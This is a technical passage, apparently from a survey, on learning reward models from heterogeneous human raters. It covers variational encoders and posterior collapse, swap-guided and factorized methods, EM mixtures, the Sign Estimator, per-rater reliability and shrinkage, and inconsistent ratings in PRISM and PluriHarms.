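Poddar and colleagues had no large public dataset of diverse raters, so they built their own datasets. In one of them, responses describe pets, and two types of simulated rater agree on the best and worst animal but disagree about the two in between. VPL predicted every choice correctly on the pairs that divided the types, while a pooled reward model was right on 63 percent of them. The pooled model's accuracy on all pairs was 95 percent, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still predict poorly on the pairs where raters differ.

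The harder tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated rater always preferred the response with the higher score on one quality. The tests excluded pairs on which all the raters agreed, and the encoder received two to eight of a rater's answers to questions from a fixed list. With two types of rater, VPL built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted 74.8 percent of choices, against 49.8 percent for the pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.5 and 53.5 percent.

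They also flipped some of the answers that went into the encoder. VPL still beat the pooled model with a quarter flipped. With half flipped, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the pooled model. This is good evidence that VPL's advantage came from the rater's choices. But these raters were scoring criteria, each with a single fixed priority, rather than people.

### Posterior collapse

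VPL can fail in a way that is easy to miss: the encoder gives nearly the same distribution to every rater, and the reward model learns to predict choices without using $z$. The system is then a pooled reward model with an unused input. Researchers who work with similar networks call this *posterior collapse*, after the posterior, which is the distribution over $z$ given the rater's choices. Kim and Kim (2026) reported it in VPL in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

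Collapse sustains itself once it starts. If $z$ carries no information, using it doesn't improve the reward model's predictions. If the reward model doesn't use $z$, any departure from the prior adds to the penalty without improving prediction, so training pushes the encoder back to the prior. Kim and Kim confirmed that collapsed models make little use of $z$: when they replaced a rater's $z$ with random noise, the predicted probabilities hardly changed.

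They measured collapse by counting *active units*, the entries of $z$ whose mean varies across raters by more than a small threshold. On the version of UltraFeedback with four types, none of the 1,024 entries was active with either of two Llama models at any of three penalty weights. VPL's accuracy was 57.0 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model and 57.1 percent with the 8-billion-parameter model, both within half a point of pooling's accuracy.

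The penalty alone can't explain this collapse. With two types, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest $\beta$, while about 90 percent of its entries were active when $\beta$ was ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. Ambiguous choices make the encoder's early output unstable, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full text and can predict many choices from it without knowing the rater. Their results on the pets data are consistent with the second cause, since VPL predicted 99.7 percent of choices with the smaller Llama model but only 75.3 percent with the larger one.

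An encoder can also avoid collapse without being useful. With two rater types and 88 percent of entries active, VPL scored 62.4 percent and the pooled model 62.3 percent. The encoder distinguished between sets of choices, but not in a way that helped predict the next choice.

These figures are far from the 25-point lead that Poddar and colleagues found on a dataset of the same name. The data probably explain part of the difference. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a pooled model can't beat 50 percent. Kim and Kim's pooled model reached 62 percent, so their test must have included pairs on which the types agreed, or more choices from one type than the other.

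### Reversing every choice

To see how a working encoder differs from a collapsed one, Kim and Kim created an opposite for each rater by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of the rater's comparisons, then ran the encoder again. A collapsed encoder gave the same output for both raters, although they disagree on every comparison. A working encoder, trained on the pets data, changed the mean from $\mu$ to roughly $-\mu$ and left the variance unchanged. This makes sense because the two raters have opposite tastes but their choices are equally informative.

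Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) adds a loss that pushes the encoder toward this pattern:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where $\ell=\log\sigma^2$, and the cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant $\eta$ sets how much the variances count. If the encoder returns the same output for a rater and the rater's opposite, the part of the loss for the means is at its maximum of 1. If the means are opposite and the variances equal, the whole loss is 0.

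SPL makes two other changes. First, it passes $z$ through a *flow*, a series of reversible transformations that can turn a single bell curve into a distribution with several peaks. The flow shifts $z$ by an amount that depends on the encoder's information about the part of a rater's choices that a swap reverses, and stretches it by an amount that depends on the encoder's information about the rest. Second, the reward model uses $z$ to set how much to scale and shift each entry of the response's embedding, instead of placing $z$ beside the embedding.

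Kim and Kim saw no collapse in any of their main tests of SPL. The accuracies below are for the larger Llama model.

| Simulated raters | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The improvement is large with four rater types and small with two. It also depends on how many choices the encoder receives. With two to four choices per rater and the smaller model, SPL scored 58.1 percent on the four types, about one percentage point above pooling.

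The swap loss's own contribution is less clear. With the larger model and four types, VPL still collapsed fully when only that loss was added. The flow and the new use of $z$ reached 62.1 percent accuracy without the loss, almost the same as the full system's 62.2 percent. But with the smaller model, removing the loss cut accuracy from 61.6 to 58.5 percent, even though 79 percent of the entries stayed active.

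The mirror pattern also constrains the preferences that raters share. Kim and Kim's derivation requires the reward gap $\Delta$ between two responses to change sign whenever $z$ does, so that $\Delta(-z)=-\Delta(z)$. This gives $\Delta(0)=0$, so a rater at the centre of the prior would be indifferent between any two responses, including a true answer and a false one. SPL only trains the encoder toward the pattern and doesn't force the reward model to satisfy it. If a reward model did satisfy it, $z$ would have to encode the preferences raters share as well as those that distinguish them.

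### Comparing raters with common tastes

VPL and SPL estimate each rater's position without using tastes that raters share. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* adds shared tastes by combining an encoder with LoRe's low-rank rewards. Its method, variational reward factorization (VRF), learns $K$ ways of scoring a response and represents each rater and each way of scoring as a Gaussian in the same space. A rater's weight on each way of scoring depends on how close the two Gaussians are.

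The encoder gives each of the rater's choices a curve of its own, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. VRF then multiplies the curves together:

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

so that clear choices count for more than ambiguous ones. Suppose that one choice suggests a position of 2 with variance 0.5, and another suggests −1 with variance 2. The combined estimate is 1.4, close to the clearer choice, with variance 0.4.

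The formula for $\sigma_u^2$ doesn't include the means, so disagreement among a rater's choices doesn't affect it. Two choices with means of +2 and −2 give the same variance as two with means of 0, if their individual variances are the same. The model can be less certain about an inconsistent rater only if the encoder assigns larger variances to individual choices, and the encoder computes each of those variances without using the other choices.

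To turn positions into weights, VRF computes the distance from the rater to each direction, using the squared differences between their means and between their standard deviations. It then converts the distances into positive weights that sum to 1, giving nearer directions more weight. Once the language model has processed a new rater's choices, computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights to each new rater.

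VRF also makes weaker predictions when the scoring directions disagree. If $m$ is the weighted average of the reward gaps along the $K$ directions and $v$ is their variance under the same weights, the predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

For example, a rater may put equal weight on two directions, one favouring response A by 3 and the other favouring response B by 1. The average gap is 1 in favour of A, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would predict A with 73 percent probability. Accounting for the variance of 4 lowers this to 65 percent.

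The VRF experiments used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on new raters from the most varied simulated population in the PersonalLLM benchmark, from TL;DR (comparisons of Reddit summaries), and from PRISM.

| New raters | Pooled | VPL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 90.5% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR | 60.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
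| PRISM | 60.2% | 58.8% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On real raters, VRF gained 2.0 and 1.4 points over pooling, with results varying by about one point from run to run. VPL was worse than pooling on all three, so an encoder can hurt performance as well as collapse. VRF's probabilities were also more trustworthy on PRISM, where the average mismatch between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, but this mismatch didn't improve on TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per rater, the setting in the table.

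Much of VRF's advantage depended on its prior. Its penalty pulls raters toward any of the $K$ common tastes, while VPL's pulls every rater toward a single centre. When the researchers gave VRF a single centre instead, accuracy averaged over old and new raters fell by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM, 1.8 on TL;DR and 1.6 on PRISM.

### Sorting raters into types

A mixture model makes the stronger assumption that each rater belongs to exactly one of $K$ types, each with its own reward. Fitting the rewards would be easy if the raters' types were known, and vice versa, but the data include neither. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between assigning types and fitting rewards.

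Suppose that every comparison offers a concise answer and a detailed one. Raters of one type pick the concise answer with probability 0.8 and raters of the other type with probability 0.2, and the types are equally common. A rater picks the concise answer four times in five. The probability that this rater belongs to the first type is

$$\frac{0.8^4\times 0.2}{0.8^4\times 0.2+0.2^4\times 0.8}=\frac{0.08192}{0.08320}\approx 0.985$$

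Each concise choice multiplies the odds that the rater is the first type by four, and each detailed choice divides them by four. A rater who makes three more concise choices than detailed ones therefore has odds of 64 to 1 of being the first type. Calculating these probabilities for every rater is called the expectation step, or E-step.

The maximization step, or M-step, refits each type to all raters' labels, weighting each rater by their probability of belonging to that type. Suppose half the raters picked the concise answer in four of five comparisons and the other half in one of five. EM starts with poor guesses of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two types' probabilities of picking the concise answer. The E-step gives raters in the first half a 0.77 probability of belonging to the first type, and those in the second half a 0.23 probability. The M-step then moves the first type's probability of picking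 the concise answer to $0.77\times0.8+0.23\times0.2=0.66$. The next two rounds raise it to 0.73 and then 0.77, and the estimates for the two types settle near 0.79 and 0.21.

EM's result depends on the starting guess. If both types start at 0.5, every rater is equally likely to belong to either, so both types receive the same weighted data and their estimates remain identical. EM then returns the pooled answer, much like a collapsed encoder.

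With full reward models, the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\sigma(\Delta_{k,ij})}{\sum_{l}\pi_{l}\prod_j\sigma(\Delta_{l,ij})}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of raters who belong to type $k$, and $\Delta_{k,ij}$ is the gap that type $k$'s reward gives between the chosen and rejected responses in the rater's $j$th comparison. The M-step fits each reward to everyone's choices, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, and sets $\pi_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters.

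EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, applies the same procedure to policies. Its M-step trains one policy per type with DPO on the weighted choices. The E-step then uses the rewards implicit in those policies to update the probabilities.

### Why one label is not enough

EM requires several choices from each rater. If each rater in the example makes only one, an even mix of types will choose the concise response with probability $\tfrac12(0.8+0.2)=0.5$, the same as raters who all choose at random. So no amount of such data can distinguish a population with firm, opposed tastes from one with no preference.

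A second label from each rater separates the two populations:

| Population | Both concise | One of each | Both detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of types | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| All choosing at random | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Raters with firm tastes repeat themselves, and raters who choose at random do so only half the time.

Two labels still don't determine what the types are. A population in which 64 percent of raters pick the concise answer with probability 0.725 and the other 36 percent with probability 0.1 gives the same three frequencies as the even mix. Because the three frequencies sum to 100 percent, only two are independent, which is too few to determine three unknowns (the two probabilities and the share of one type). A third label would distinguish the populations, since 26.0 percent of raters would choose the concise answer all three times under the even mix and 24.4 percent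 under the other. Detecting so small a difference would take thousands of raters.

This example repeats one kind of comparison. When comparisons vary, a developer can learn something about the mix even from single votes by assuming a particular form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of known features. But the conclusion then depends on that form being right.

### Mixtures in practice

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned a vector of 16 numbers for each of 21 people who had compared Reddit summaries. They sorted the people into two groups by the similarity of their vectors and trained a reward model for each group. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time, against 52.1 percent for one pooled model, all close to chance. They give no margin of error and call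 the work preliminary.

The groups may be due to chance. The highest cosine similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues mention between two of these vectors is 0.45. Among 21 random vectors of the same length, about 15 of the 210 pairs would have a similarity above 0.45 or below -0.45.

A *mixture-of-experts* reward model sounds similar but makes a different assumption. It contains several reward functions, the experts, and a small network called a router that decides how much weight each gets. If the router's only input is the prompt, the reward is

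$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

and it is the same for every rater. Such a model can favour brevity for a quick factual question and detail for a tutorial, but it can't represent two people who want different answers to the same question. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* mentions one design of this kind, which routes by text and infers nothing about the rater.

A mixture of experts and a mixture of rater types make different predictions when the same person votes twice. Suppose two equally weighted rewards put the concise answer ahead by 4 and behind by 4. A mixture of experts averages them to a gap of 0, so it predicts an even split on every vote, regardless of how the rater voted before. A mixture of rater types also predicts an even split on the first vote, but it predicts that a rater's second vote on a similar pair will match the first about 96 percent of the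 time. A router could make the same prediction if it also received the rater's past choices, but it would then have the same function as VRF's encoder.

### How many types, and an estimator without any

Fitting a mixture requires choosing the number of types, and more types don't necessarily give a better model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) tested this in *The Sign Estimator* with 200 simulated personas. For each persona, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and obtained the probability of preferring one response over the other in each of 43,834 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH. They fitted a linear reward to each persona's probabilities and treated these 200 rewards as the truth, so they could check how well a method recovers the population's average reward.

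Aouad and colleagues sampled raters from these personas, took five choices from each, and ran an EM algorithm with two, three and five types. Two types recovered the average better than pooling did, and better than three or five types. They suggest that more types leave less data for each, or that EM settled on a poor solution. The personas had 200 different rewards, so no small number of types was correct, and two was the best compromise for the data available.

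Their own method did better than any of these mixtures without using types or a record of who voted. The Sign Estimator keeps a single reward $u$ but changes the loss. For each comparison $i$, let $c_i$ be +1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 if the second. The estimator then picks the reward that maximises

$$\sum_i c_i\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(x_i,y_{1,i})-u(x_i,y_{2,i})\big)$$

which amounts to maximising the number of votes that the reward gets right. The usual loss also depends on how confident each prediction was. Since the sign function jumps from −1 to +1, Aouad and colleagues train with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training goes on.

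The estimator works if raters' utilities are symmetric around the average. Suppose the average utility gap between two responses is +1, with half the raters at +4 and half at −2. Their chances of choosing the first response are 98 and 12 percent, or 55 percent overall, so the majority favors the response with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair when the distribution is symmetric. A reward that agrees with each majority then ranks responses by average utility, but it doesn't recover the size of the differences.

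The usual loss can get that order wrong even under symmetry, because it gives more weight to raters whose choice probabilities are closer to 50 percent. Aouad and colleagues show that when the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward is proportional to a weighted average of the raters' rewards. Each rater's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rater's chance of choosing the first response. The value of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.105 for a rater who chooses the first response 88 percent of the time, and about 0.018 for one who chooses it 2 percent of the time.

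With the personas, the angle between the estimated and true average rewards fell from 63 degrees under pooling to 41 degrees under the Sign Estimator (0 would be a perfect match). The share of pairs on which the estimate favoured the wrong response fell from about 12 to 8 percent. These personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it. However, the comparison covers only the average reward, while a mixture also supplies a reward for each type, which a developer would need to tailor responses to different people.

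The new loss matters when one reward has to fit many pairs. On a single pair, pooling and the Sign Estimator both follow the majority. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, pooling ranked B first, although majorities preferred A to both B and C. The Sign Estimator would rank A first, because the order A, B, C agrees with every majority.

The Sign Estimator therefore doesn't help a minority with strong preferences. In the earlier example, where a majority mildly preferred A and a minority strongly preferred B, it would favour A, as pooling does. Utilities in that population aren't symmetric around the average, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

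## How can carelessness and different use of the scale be told apart from different values?

Mixture models and encoders treat lasting differences between raters as differences in taste. Older models from statistics and psychology assume instead that each question has one right answer and that people differ only in how often they find it.

### Models with one right answer

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses expectation-maximization to estimate each rater's error rates together with the right answers. The 1960 Rasch model, designed for tests, defines the probability of a correct answer as the logistic function of a person's ability minus the question's difficulty.

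Suppose three raters label prompts as harmful or harmless. Half the prompts are harmful, and the raters are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the first rater labels a prompt harmful and the other two label it harmless, the odds that it is harmful are $9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 4$ to 1, so the first rater's label outweighs the other two combined.

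A developer can work out these accuracies without an answer key. The first rater will agree with each of the others on 58 percent of prompts, and the other two will agree with each other on 52 percent. If raters err equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, the only accuracies that produce these rates are 90, 60 and 60 percent or 10, 40 and 40 percent. The developer can rule out the second set by assuming that raters usually do better than chance.

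The method goes wrong when raters disagree about values. Suppose five raters, none of them careless, split into a camp of three and a camp of two that give opposite labels to every prompt. A model that starts from the majority's labels will estimate that three raters are always right and two are always wrong, because it can represent disagreement only as error.

### A reliability for each rater

The Bradley–Terry model can include rater error in a similar way. Like the sensitivity in MixDPO, a reliability $b_k$ multiplies the reward gap, but it belongs to rater $k$, and the reward $s$ is the same for everyone:

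$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(b_k\,[s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)]\big)$$

If response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with $b_k=3$ chooses A 95 percent of the time, and a rater with $b_k=0.3$ chooses A 57 percent of the time. A rater with $b_k=0$ chooses at random.

When a developer fits this model, votes from reliable raters have more influence on the shared reward. Suppose the developer knows that the gap between A and B is either +1 or −1. A vote for A from the first rater multiplies the odds of +1 by $e^3$, or about 20. A vote for A from the second rater multiplies them by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Ten votes from the second rater therefore match one from the first.

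The votes determine reward and reliability only up to a common scale. If a developer doubles $s$ and halves every $b_k$, each product stays the same, and so does the probability of every vote. Reversing the sign of $s$ and of every $b_k$ also leaves these probabilities unchanged. The data can identify the ratio between two raters' reliabilities, such as one rater being ten times as reliable as the other, but the developer has to set the overall scale, for example by making the average reliability 1.

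Reliability can also depend on circumstances. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace the separate $b_k$ with a function of the context $c$, meaning whatever the developer knows about the rater:

$$b(c) = \psi_0(c) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(c)$$

The features $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and training estimates the weights $\gamma$. Because $\psi_0$ has no weight to estimate, it sets the scale. Without it, doubling $\gamma$ and halving the reward would make no difference. Fitting alternates between small improvements to the reward and to $\gamma$, because the problem is well behaved in either one alone but not in both together. The proof that this procedure finds the right values requires a starting guess already close to them.

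Liu and colleagues applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using participants' demographics and experience with language models as the context. Participants aged 55 to 64 had a reliability 0.28 above the baseline group, and those somewhat familiar with language models were 0.20 above it. Fluent English added only 0.01. For a rater with a reliability of 1, an extra 0.28 raises the chance of choosing the better of two responses from 73 to 78 percent when the gap between them is 1. All these effects were statistically significant, with very narrow margins of error. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though each participant supplied about 28 on average.

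These coefficients don't establish that older participants were more careful. The model has only one reward, so a group whose tastes are closer to it will also appear more reliable. Suppose a rater agrees with the common reward on every factual question and disagrees with it on every political one. If there are equal numbers of each, with equal reward gaps between answers, the best-fitting reliability is 0, the same as for someone who answers at random. A person who firmly prefers short answers can even get a negative reliability if the common reward favours long ones, although Liu and colleagues describe raters with zero or negative reliability as non-expert or even adversarial.

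### A slope and an offset for each rater

Numerical scores contain information that choices don't, because they also reflect how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training a pooled reward model. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it is a single-author workshop paper, so its results need independent confirmation. The method fits a straight line for each rater $k$:

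$$\text{score}_{ki} = \alpha_k\, r(x_i,y_i) + \beta_k + \text{noise}$$

The slope $\alpha_k$ is how many points the rater's score rises for each unit of reward. The offset $\beta_k$ is the score the rater gives when the reward is zero. A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses the ends of the scale has a steep slope.

A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so Raj applies shrinkage to each rater's slope and offset. For the offset, the result is

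$$\beta_k^{\text{shrunk}} = w_k\,\hat\beta_k + (1-w_k)\,\bar\beta, \qquad w_k = \frac{t^2}{t^2+V_k}$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimate from the rater's own scores and $\bar\beta$ is the population's value. The variance $t^2$ measures how much offsets truly differ between raters, and $V_k$ measures how much error there is in this rater's own estimate. The slope has the same formula with its own variances. To estimate $t^2$, Raj takes the variance of the raters' separate estimates and subtracts the average $V_k$, because part of the spread between those estimates is error.

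In PRISM, $t^2$ for the offset is about 116, and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 23.5 points (a variance of about 552). Suppose the population's offset is 60, the estimate from one rater's own scores is 80, and rewards are centred so that they average zero over this rater's responses. If the rater gave six scores, $V_k = 552/6 = 92$ and the weight on the rater's own estimate is $116/(116+92) = 0.56$, so the shrunk offset is about 71. With 40 scores, the weight rises to 0.89 and the shrunk offset to about 78.

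This weight minimises the expected squared error. With six scores, that error is 92 with the rater's own estimate, 116 with the population's value, and about 51 with the blend. Shrinkage is stronger for slopes. For the PRISM participants with the least data, $V_k$ is about four times $t^2$, so their own slopes get a weight of about 0.2.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting scores not used in fitting. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on the 100-point scale.

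| Lines fitted | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Shrinkage matters most for raters with little data. Separate lines needed about 20 scores per rater to match the common line, while shrunken lines beat it with five. With about three scores, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common one. The gain was also smaller on harder tests. When Raj held out whole conversations, the error fell by 5.88 percent, compared with 8.13 percent for P-GenRM, which assigns people to learned prototypes.

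Fitting a separate line for each rater doesn't change which of two responses the model ranks higher for that rater, provided the slope is positive. If $r_1 > r_2$, then $\alpha_k r_1 + \beta_k > \alpha_k r_2 + \beta_k$. Held-out pairwise accuracy was 68.34 percent with both the common line and the shrunken lines. One participant had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the overall accuracy.

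The model's confidence can change. The gap between two scores by the same rater is $\alpha_k(r_1-r_2)$, so the slope has the same effect as the reliability $b_k$, while the offset cancels out. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7 percent on average, though it hardly improved for the typical pair. The slopes must have produced this improvement, since offsets cancel, although Raj attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

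Most of the improvement in predicting scores came from learning which raters give high scores. Shrunken offsets alone cut the error by 7.46 percent, which is 87 percent of the full gain. This gain remained even when the rewards were permuted so that they carried no information about the responses. Adding slopes cut the error by about one more percentage point, but only with real rewards. On PluriHarms, however, offsets alone and slopes alone each made predictions worse, while using both reduced the error by 9.66 percent.

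A low offset may come from strict use of the scale, but the rater may also dislike chatbots, or may have asked harder questions and received worse answers, since PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Slopes are ambiguous too. Raj found that differences between PRISM participants' slopes were much larger than rating noise would produce, and interprets them as differences in values. But someone who uses the ends of the scale consistently, from one conversation to the next, would also have a distinctive slope.

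Demographics explained little of this variation. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with participants' age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it accounted for 1.8 percent of the variance in offsets. The many significant effects in the reliability model are consistent with this result, because a large dataset can make a very small effect statistically significant. A developer who replaced each rater's record with a demographic group would lose nearly all of the correction.

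Shrinkage can also make estimates less accurate for unusual raters. In the worked case, it moves the estimate for the rater with six scores 9 of the 20 points toward the population value, even if the rater's offset really is 80. If members of an underrepresented group also tend to give fewer scores, shrinkage will move their estimates the most. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 72 percent of raters and hurt 28 percent, and recommends checking minority raters separately when extreme views matter for a decision.

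### Answers without a settled preference

Estimating a reliability or fitting a line for each rater assumes that the rater has a stable opinion, which the score expresses with some noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this assumption is often false.

Sometimes a rater has no opinion, and survey researchers call the resulting answer a *non-attitude*. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In other cases people form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, which psychologists call a *constructed preference*. Another participant scored the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The participant may have found the reply balanced one time and evasive the other.

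Raters with firm opinions may also be answering different questions, as with the different readings of "helpful".

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The remaining case looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled. They relied on judgment and based much of the classification on the topic. For example, they counted every conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no basis for a preference about greetings. Since they selected cases for their inconsistency, the figures can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

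One objection is that a richer noise model could account for all of this, for example by giving inconsistent raters a low $b_k$. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, and that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, since a small reward gap is a good description of someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts. But they argue that a single noise setting combines cases that need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but reword a question that people understand in different ways.

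### Repeating the question

Repeated items can separate some of these cases, and a rater's ranking of responses can separate others.

| Source of an unusual answer | Does the rater repeat it? | Does the rater's ranking differ from others'? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or generous scoring | Yes | No |
| Different values | Yes | Yes |
| Different reading of "helpful" | Yes | Yes |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Less often, especially after rewording | Depends on the occasion |
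| No opinion, or carelessness | Only by chance | At random |

Neither test shows whether raters hold different values or just interpreted the question differently. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters in interviews what they took the criteria to mean, or checking whether particular items work differently in different groups. The tests also miss a consistent bias toward a feature such as length, and conditions such as time pressure that shift all raters' judgments in the same direction.

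Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring each rater's consistency by showing them 5 to 8 percent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5 percent of the items on a $5,000 job adds only $250. Each rater should have at least 15 to 20 repeats, because fewer would give a poor estimate of their consistency.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it contains a few pairs of prompts that make much the same request in different words. On three such pairs, a rater's two scores differed by at most 15 points in 71 percent of cases and by over 30 in 17 percent. In the most extreme case, one rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the wording as the only difference between these prompts, although a rater could reasonably find one request more alarming than the other.

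### Is inconsistency a property of the rater?

To measure inconsistency across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They asked three language models to assign the themes and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

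Suppose someone scores five privacy prompts at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, a variance of 50. If random sets of five of that rater's scores have an average variance of 500, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within the theme are as spread out as their scores on unrelated prompts. Because raters are compared with themselves, using the whole scale doesn't by itself make someone look inconsistent. Most raters' average ratio was below 1, and the averages fell along a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters.

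A high ratio can also come from careful judgment. A theme may include both mild and serious requests, which an attentive rater should score far apart. For example, PluriHarms contains a question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college and another about the personal details a school records for its pupils, and both could count as privacy. A rater who scores the first at 5 and the second at 90 adds to the variance within the theme, even if they would give the same scores again.

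If inconsistency depended only on the rater, a rater-conditioned model could handle it with one reliability parameter per rater. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 2,216 of these ratios from 97 raters and estimated how much of the variance lay between raters and how much between themes, which allows a test of this.

| Source of variation in inconsistency | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0.008 | 11% |
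| Theme | 0.036 | 51% |
| Remainder | 0.026 | 37% |

The rater's identity accounts for only about a ninth of the variation that remains after allowing for recorded traits, and those traits explained little or nothing. A rater tag would therefore miss most of this inconsistency. The prompt's theme matters more, so a model could let reliability depend on it. The formula for $b(c)$ would allow this, although Liu, Lu and Sun used only participants' profiles in their PRISM experiment. Part of the remaining variation may reflect how steady a rater is on particular themes, but part is surely estimation error, because some ratios come from only five scores.

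When Raj fitted the lines to each participant's earlier scores and tested them on later ones, the error still fell by 7.55 percent. A rater's offset, or how high they tend to score, is thus fairly steady over time, whereas their consistency seems to depend much more on what they are scoring. This difference affects what a rater tag can do.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding unstable answers before deciding how to combine people's preferences. Their main evidence that this matters is that 18.6 percent of PluriHarms verdicts reversed when they removed inconsistent raters. Fewer verdicts changed in a more detailed analysis in the same paper, where they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. They counted a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. Compared with the whole group, the more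 consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts and the less consistent half on 11.

Seventeen of 150 prompts is about 11 percent. Only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to the headline figure of 18.6 percent, so that figure may combine them. Removing any half of the raters would probably reverse some verdicts, because most of the prompts were borderline, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when a random half is removed.

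The finding that inconsistent raters give lower harm scores is harder to dismiss. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above the median, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers make pooled judgments too permissive.

The same correlation supports an objection to filtering. A strict rater who scores every privacy prompt near 90 has low variance within that theme, while a permissive rater who objects only to the worst cases has high variance and can look inconsistent despite having a stable view. Removing the permissive rater makes the data look cleaner but also removes a minority's values. The sixty-year-old findings about people without opinions don't show whether these raters are inconsistent or have stable views.

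Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers, especially with a strict threshold. They suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight as a milder alternative, but this also reduces the influence of a permissive minority if its views are misclassified as noise. Neither approach has been tested to see whether it produces a better reward model. Judging raters by their consistency on exact repeats would be fairer than judging them by variance within a theme, because a permissive rater who gives the same low scores twice would pass.

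## What do the votes determine about the part of the reward that raters share?

Enough votes can identify each rater's reward gaps between responses, but they can't determine the component of the reward that raters share. This is true even if every rater is attentive, has a settled view and answers the same question the same way twice. Suppose each rater's reward is split into a shared component and a deviation, $r_k = s + d_k$. A developer can add any function $h(x,y)$ to $s$ and subtract it from every $d_k$ without changing any rater's reward, so the probability of every vote stays the same.

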